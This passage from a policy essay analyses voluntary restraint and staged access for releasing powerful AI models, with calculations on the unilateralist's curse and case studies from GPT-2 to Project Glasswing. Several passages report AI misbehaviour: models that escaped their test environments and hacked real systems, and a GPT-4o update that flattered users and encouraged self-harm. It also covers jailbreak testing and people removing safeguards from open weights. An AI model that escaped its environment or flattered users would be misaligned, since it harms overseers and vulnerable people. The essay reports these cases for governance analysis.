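Consultation can therefore create the curse it is meant to prevent. If only one scientist knows a secret whose disclosure has a true value of −1, the chance that she wrongly discloses it is 15.9%. If she tells four colleagues and each of the five decides separately, the chance of a wrongful disclosure rises to 57.8%. If all five agree to follow a majority vote, it falls to 3.1%. She should therefore get her colleagues to agree to respect the group's decision before she tells them the secret. She could also describe what the discovery can do without explaining how it works, as government evaluators do when they publish a model's test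 scores but not the attacks it wrote.

### Recombinant DNA and journal screening

Biologists have used both a temporary pause and a lasting system of consultation. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop this research until they could discuss the risks. Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

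During the pause, each laboratory gave up only some months of research, and none had to abandon the field or accept a permanent ban. The work also required skill and equipment that few people outside established laboratories had in 1974. A scientist who broke the pause to gain credit for a discovery would have had to publish it, revealing the breach to the colleagues who reviewed their papers and grants. Because of these conditions, the moratorium is good evidence that a profession can pause, but weaker evidence that rival companies can.

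Journals later set up a more permanent check. In 2001 and 2002, researchers published studies of a modified mousepox virus that could overcome genetic resistance in mice and of how to make poliovirus from chemical ingredients. Some people thought these papers could help someone build a biological weapon. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse, and to seek outside advice before publishing them.

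The journals' screening had no legal force. Bostrom and colleagues thought compliance "may have helped" to lift the curse, but nobody knows how many dangerous papers it stopped. If every journal screened equally well, an author rejected by one would gain nothing by trying another. But if one journal were careless, its editor could publish what all the others had rejected. An author could also post the work online without any editor's approval, just as a developer can upload model weights without asking anyone.

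### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company published a much smaller version but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it for spam, fake accounts and misleading news. OpenAI said it wasn't sure this was the right decision, and called the decision an experiment in how AI researchers might handle dangerous work.

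The fear now looks exaggerated. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024), looking back on his time at OpenAI, described the people behind GPT-2 as "wild-eyed technologists" who had made "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. But two groups soon tested whether a norm of restraint could hold, which is a separate question from whether GPT-2 needed one.

Leahy (2019) announced on 6 June that he had tried to replicate the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he described training it for about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips, which he thought was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. He had already shared his code and instructions for rebuilding the training data, and he intended to publish the weights too. But he explained his reasons in a long essay and invited people to change his mind.

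A conversation with OpenAI apparently didn't persuade him, but replies to his essay did, along with a longer talk with a researcher who contacted him because of it. On 13 June he announced that he would keep the weights private. He still doubted that this model was dangerous, but he wanted to show good faith, because somebody would eventually build one that was, and he thought developers should be in the habit of cooperating before then. He deferred to others in the way Bostrom and colleagues had in mind, without an authority having to make him.

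Leahy also gave up much less by withholding his model than he would have with a full-strength copy, because tests showed that it was weaker than even the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published. In his *Addendum* he argued that someone might still use it as a starting point for a better model, and that releasing it would undermine his message.

Researchers at Brown University made the opposite choice later that year and published their model's weights. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had reproduced many of OpenAI's results with computing worth about $50,000. The researchers reasoned that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, that "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written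 text.

The people behind the Brown release meant well and had a serious argument, as the theory of the curse assumes. They had tried several times to contact OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success. OpenAI had by then published a version with 774 million parameters, so the Brown release added only the step from that version to the full-sized model. Still, consultation had changed only the mind of Leahy, the one person who asked for it, and his restraint could not keep a full-sized model from the public once anyone else with $50,000 disagreed.

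### Voluntary testing by the US government

American companies now consult the government before many releases. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

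President Trump extended this approach on 2 June in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

- ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of a classified test of hacking ability
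- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order also rules out using these provisions to require a licence or permit for developing or publishing a model, so the developer still decides whether to release it.

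Advice can weaken the curse even if developers are free to ignore it. Suppose the government's estimate of a release's value is as accurate as a developer's, with an independent error, and each of the five developers acts on the average of that estimate and its own. The chance that at least one publishes a model with a true value of −1 falls from 57.8% to 24.2%. If one of the five consults nobody, the chance is 33.7%. These gains depend on the developers learning the government's real opinion. The executive order lets officials share assessments "as appropriate", so a developer may learn less than the government knows.

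The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, for which advance advice is most valuable because their release is irreversible. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to such models.

The exemption also worried some of the exempt companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit models. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that seemed to have official approval. The large companies had accepted the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out that the administration was still keeping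 it secret in mid-October.

Some critics doubt that companies are free to refuse. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner called the framework "voluntary" in name only, since the June order against Anthropic implicitly threatened other developers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad release. It may have agreed with the officials about the risk, or it may have feared the same treatment as Anthropic. If it acted out of fear, its restraint is evidence of the government's power rather than of a strong voluntary norm.

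### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back findings more dangerous than GPT-2. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also strengthening their models' safeguards to stop users getting help with similar attacks.

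Either company could have published its discovery, and a published mathematical method is as hard to recall as released model weights. Both had a reason to publish, since breaking widely used cryptography would be a spectacular demonstration of a new model. But their own systems depend on the same cryptography, so publishing the method would have exposed them too. Both could also consult the same government without telling the public, or necessarily each other, how the attacks work.

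Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company seems to have withheld the later findings because of the harm they could do, rather than because it keeps all such research secret.

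The restraint has a natural end, because the secret will be worth much less to attackers once organisations have switched to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Other organisations may take longer, and the companies acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two teams had found such weaknesses independently within months, so a third probably will too. Outsiders cannot judge how much time remains, because the companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

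Partial secrecy also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and officials coordinated their statements. On 2 December, the NSA had urged a faster switch, three days before the companies explained what they had found. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) read the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent. But readers had to trust the two companies and the government about this, because they are keeping secret the evidence that would settle the matter. The announcement may also have encouraged other researchers to look for the same weaknesses, now that they know the weaknesses exist.

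### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more organised form of restraint in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). They wanted developers to agree in advance on what they would do if a test revealed a dangerous ability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
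3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose one of five companies finds that its new model can help design a pathogen. Under the scheme, the other four also stop work that might produce the same ability, so the first company does not fall behind for testing honestly. If the others could carry on, a developer would have a reason to test less thoroughly to avoid finding a dangerous ability.

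This reverses the usual form of the curse, because one failed test can stop everyone. If each of the five developers has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, at least one false alarm will occur 22.6% of the time. But a pause is easier to undo than a release, and the fourth step gives researchers a chance to discover the mistake. The scheme therefore replaces some permanent errors with a larger number of temporary ones, which is worthwhile if pauses are short.

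Notifying other developers about a dangerous ability, like any consultation about dangerous information, reveals that the ability is possible, and an unscrupulous developer might try to reproduce it. Identifying the type of danger without describing the training method would limit this risk, but the notice might then be too vague for the others to know which work to stop.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause separately under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, let a single auditor test all their models and trigger the pause, or obey a law that requires testing and pausing. Relying on public pressure needs the least preparation, but a developer that ignores it loses only some goodwill. Under a law, the scheme would no longer be voluntary.

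The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. If the leading AI companies agree not to develop or sell certain models, a court could treat the agreement as a cartel, whatever their motives. The US Supreme Court rejected a comparable safety defence in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

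A narrow, temporary pause after a failed test may be easier to defend than a permanent ban on price competition, but companies would still be taking a legal risk. The risk is greatest if developers sign an agreement with one another. If each company independently adopts a policy of pausing after a failed test, there is no agreement to challenge, although frequent private talks between them might suggest one. Legislators could remove most of the risk by exempting safety pauses or legally requiring them, but voluntary schemes are meant to work without government action.

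### When does voluntary restraint hold?

The number of actors matters because a norm against an irreversible step fails the first time anyone breaks it. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of keeping to the norm, the chance that all five do is 59%. With 20 developers, it is 12%. Two companies are known to have found the cryptographic weaknesses, while almost any university department could afford to copy GPT-2. As training costs fall, more developers become able to act, so voluntary restraint weakens over time even if developers become no less responsible.

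A self-interested developer will keep to a norm only if breaking it costs more than it gains. Suppose that breaking the norm brings a single gain G, but the others then stop cooperating, which costs the developer c in every later round. The developer values each round δ times as much as the one before, where δ is below 1. It will keep to the norm if

G ≤ cδ / (1 − δ)

If G is 3 and c is 1, δ must be at least 0.75. A developer that doubts it will deal with the others again has a low δ, so it will not be deterred. Biologists expected to need one another's reviews and recommendations for decades, and OpenAI and Anthropic deal with the same officials before each major release, whereas the Brown students had no ongoing relationship with OpenAI to lose.

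The formula assumes that the others always notice a breach. If they notice only half the time, the expected loss halves, and δ must be at least 0.86. Publishing weights is impossible to hide, so an agreement against it would need only somebody to watch the download sites. A pause in research is harder to enforce because a company could keep training in its own data centre, and the others might not learn of it until the finished model appeared. Coordinated pausing would therefore need inspectors or an auditor.

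When most developers hold back, the reward for publishing also increases. Suppose a company gains 0.5 if it alone publishes a powerful open model, but only 0.1 if five companies publish. If every company expects the others to publish, each wrongly publishes a model with a true value of −1 in 18.4% of cases. If the other four have promised to hold back, the fifth wrongly publishes it in 30.9% of cases. Z.ai was in a similar position in June 2026, when it published GLM-5.2 while Anthropic's best models were unavailable, and its shares rose sharply.

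An outsider of this kind need not be malicious, and consultation may still persuade it, as it persuaded Leahy. But Leahy held back a weak model that earned him nothing. A company that expects customers, investors and national prestige from a release needs a stronger reason to hold back. Under the American framework, nobody asks the Chinese developers of open models for their evidence. Until somebody does, agreements among American companies can delay the spread of abilities that only those companies have, but they can't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing an equivalent model once it has built one.

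## What does staged access solve?

Staged access works well against honest errors because it gives a developer better evidence before it takes a step that nobody can undo. The developer opens a model to successively wider groups and can stop or reverse at each step. Each developer still decides for itself, but it makes several smaller choices instead of one irreversible one, and learns from each. But staging cannot stop a rival from skipping the stages, and it lets the developer choose who benefits first.

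### The access ladder

A model can pass through four main stages.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer can learn | Can the developer undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and invited testers | What the model can do and whether it behaves as intended | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted partners | Selected organisations | How much the model helps with real work | Yes, by ending their access |
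| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up | How people misuse the model and get past its safeguards | Mostly, but not the outputs people have already collected |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own machines | Little, because nobody can monitor every copy | No |

A developer can reverse a release only while it controls the model's weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

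Even internal use can cause harm outside the company. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A developer can switch off such a model, but that doesn't undo the damage it has already done.

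### How much can a trial help?

A trial stage that cut the standard deviation of each developer's errors from 1 to 0.5 would have the same effect as the better testing described earlier. For a model with a true value of −1, the chance that at least one of five developers wrongly publishes would fall from 57.8% to 10.9%. For a lone developer, it would fall from 15.9% to 2.3%.

Better evidence also allows the release of good models that a stricter threshold would block. After the trial, a lone developer would wrongly withhold a model worth +1 only 2.3% of the time. If good and harmful models are equally common, five developers who each run a trial and then decide alone achieve an average value of 0.45 per decision, compared with 0.21 without trials. A majority vote without trials averages 0.47, so good trials can work almost as well as a vote, and no developer has to accept being outvoted.

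Halving the error takes a lot of evidence, though. Averaging four independent, equally accurate estimates halves the standard deviation, so the trial has to provide as much information as three more independent assessments, each as accurate as the one the developer made before the trial.

The trial must also test what the decision depends on. If half the variance in each developer's error came from uncertainty about what attackers would do with the weights, a trial with only trusted defenders would leave that half in place. Even if the trial removed all the other uncertainty, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.71. A lone developer would then wrongly publish 7.9% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 33.6% of the time. General hosted access can reduce some of the remaining uncertainty because the developer can see attempted misuse, but only of a model that still has its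 safeguards.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic used staged access for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the scheme, which began on 7 April with eleven outside partners. They included Microsoft, Google, Apple, the chipmaker Nvidia, two security firms, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

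By then the model had already found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Partners then tried the model on their own systems. In a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

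The trial also showed that repairs could not keep up with discovery. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed only 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

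The number of repairs is low partly because many reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. But it still affects how valuable a wider release would be, and no hacking benchmark could have revealed it. If flaws take much longer to fix than to find, giving everyone the model at once helps attackers more than it would if defenders could respond immediately. Anthropic later offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

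On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the group, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on each new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

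### Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for a few

A week later Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available through hosted access, with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model through distillation. When a classifier detected one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

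Existing Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. A biologist would therefore not gain a hacking tool, which reduces the harm if Anthropic trusts the wrong person.

Anthropic moved quickly to general access. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it called its own safeguards robust enough. Outside testers had searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks many kinds of harmful request. The UK's AISI, however, had made progress towards one in a short test. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that less than three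 months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

The company that decides when a model is ready for the next stage also profits from moving to it. If the company is too optimistic about the safeguards, staging does not remove that bias, but it makes the mistake easier to correct, as when Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's classifiers during the shutdown in June.

After the model returned, Anthropic adjusted access by type of use as well as type of user. Fable 5 blocks everyone from activities such as writing ransomware. It also blocks exploit development and penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic has better ways to limit them to "known good actors".

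Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, to avoid delaying the whole model by weeks or months. It loosened these safeguards in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 could then explain laboratory results or symptoms, but could not help with virology, toxicology or the design of molecules.

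Anthropic kept two kinds of access for later models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was open to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three access levels that security teams can apply for. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that this model, too, is available only to organisations that pass verification.

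### The November pause

In late November, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required, according to CyberScoop. This pause is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model. The company had also withheld full use of one frontier model from its own staff while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

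Safeguards that were good enough for Fable 5 were therefore not good enough for its successors, so each more capable model has to qualify for each stage of access again. Anthropic has also added a stage inside the company. Lotz reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

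The release pause has no fixed end date, and Anthropic itself will judge when its classifiers are ready. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from model-building to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcements, so investors did not obviously punish the company for caution, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

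### Tiers for open weights

Staging is harder for a developer that wants to publish its weights, because the last step is much larger than the earlier ones. *Beyond the Binary*, by Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, proposes intermediate steps. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded an agreed safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to sensitive medical data. Other researchers could work in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment where they use and study the model without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to open at any level.

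A developer can withdraw access to a sandbox, but it can't take back weights that others have downloaded. If 100 institutions held the weights and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Restricted downloads can delay general access, but a developer should allow them only if it could accept the weights becoming public.

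Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to let people run part of a model themselves while the developer keeps control. In a *split deployment*, some layers of the model run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The machines must communicate constantly, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption could in principle let people run a model only on inputs the developer has approved, but existing methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

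Before the final step of releasing a model's weights, a developer can also test privately how attackers might misuse them. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to carry out malicious tasks, as an attacker might after release. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points out that OpenAI applied its own standard without outside oversight. People have since published hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed, which is the situation the test was meant to assess.

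Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. These tests give better evidence about publishing the weights than any number of hosted trials with safeguards on, but they cannot show how many people would try to misuse the weights.

### Can developers make weights safer before publication?

Trained refusals are easy to remove, so researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. One method is to filter the training data, for example by removing texts about dangerous pathogens. Another, *unlearning*, is meant to remove such knowledge from a trained model.

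Filtering harmful material out of the training data seems to last longer than unlearning. To test a defence, researchers fine-tune the model on harmful material and count how many training steps it takes to restore the dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in March 2026, found that the best unlearning methods held for only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them, while some models trained on filtered data held for thousands. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

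Even thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable harmful training data could be a bigger obstacle, but researchers do not yet know how big. A model that never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them if someone gives it a relevant textbook or paper.

Filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss had little effect. Filtering may be much less useful for hacking, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge.

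In the formal model, safer weights raise the true value of a release but don't make developers' estimates of it more accurate. If filtering removed enough harm to raise the value from −1 to +1, publishing would be right. If it raised the value only to −0.5, the harm would be easier to overlook, and a lone developer would wrongly publish 30.9% of the time instead of 15.9%. Each mistake would do half as much damage, so the expected loss would hardly change. With five developers, the expected loss would fall from 0.58 to 0.42.

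### When a rival does not wait

A less cautious rival can make a developer's staged release irrelevant. In April 2022 OpenAI, which had already released GPT-2 in stages, announced DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI admitted a small group of users at first and in July began inviting a million people from its waiting list. On 22 August, while the waiting list was still in place, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a similar model. Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter, but anyone running the model could switch it off.

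OpenAI ended the waiting list five weeks later. It said that experience with earlier users had helped it improve its safety systems, though competition may also have hurried the decision. OpenAI's caution still limited misuse of DALL·E 2 but could not stop people from using the alternative. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

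Text models followed a similar pattern in 2025. Anthropic judged that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and kept its weights private. At about the same time, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an update of its open model R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* uses this contrast to show how one company can undercut another's caution, but acknowledges that those benchmarks did not measure the dangers that worried Anthropic.

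If four of five developers ran trials that halved their errors and the fifth ran none, the chance of a wrongful release would be 23.3%, compared with 10.9% if all five ran trials and 57.8% if none did. The calculation assumes that the fifth developer is no more optimistic than the others and that its model is equally dangerous.

Supporters of staging can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. About seven months after Glasswing began, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. But the delay helps only if defenders use it to repair flaws, and the May figure of 75 flaws repaired out of 530 suggests that extra months alone are not enough.

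Rivals may also copy staged access. OpenAI gives vetted researchers and partners fuller access to its hacking models, and Z.ai tried GLM-5.3 with selected security partners for two weeks before publishing it. But the trial did not change Z.ai's decision to publish.

### Who benefits first?

Staged access concentrates control in a private developer. The developer chooses which companies can find their own flaws first, and a security firm with access may win customers from one without it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the point in its title. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* notes that under Project Glasswing, Anthropic decides who should get such a model.

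Most of the launch partners were large American companies. By June about 200 organisations had been offered access, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A small company outside the programme had to wait, even if its software badly needed checking.

Starting with large suppliers makes sense because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the repair benefits, including people who will never have access to Mythos. Anthropic also admitted Google and Microsoft, which build competing models, so it did not keep the advantage to itself. An organisation that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI, whose access The Next Web describes as broader but still limited to verified users. If a single release authority turned it down, the organisation would have nowhere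 else to apply.

These replies explain why Anthropic's choices may have been sensible, but they do not make the company accountable for them. The October programme lets security teams apply instead of waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still runs it. In April the company suggested that an independent body, bringing together businesses and governments, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects such as Glasswing. Such a body could choose early users by published criteria and hear appeals from those it rejected, even if it had no power to stop a developer from releasing a model.
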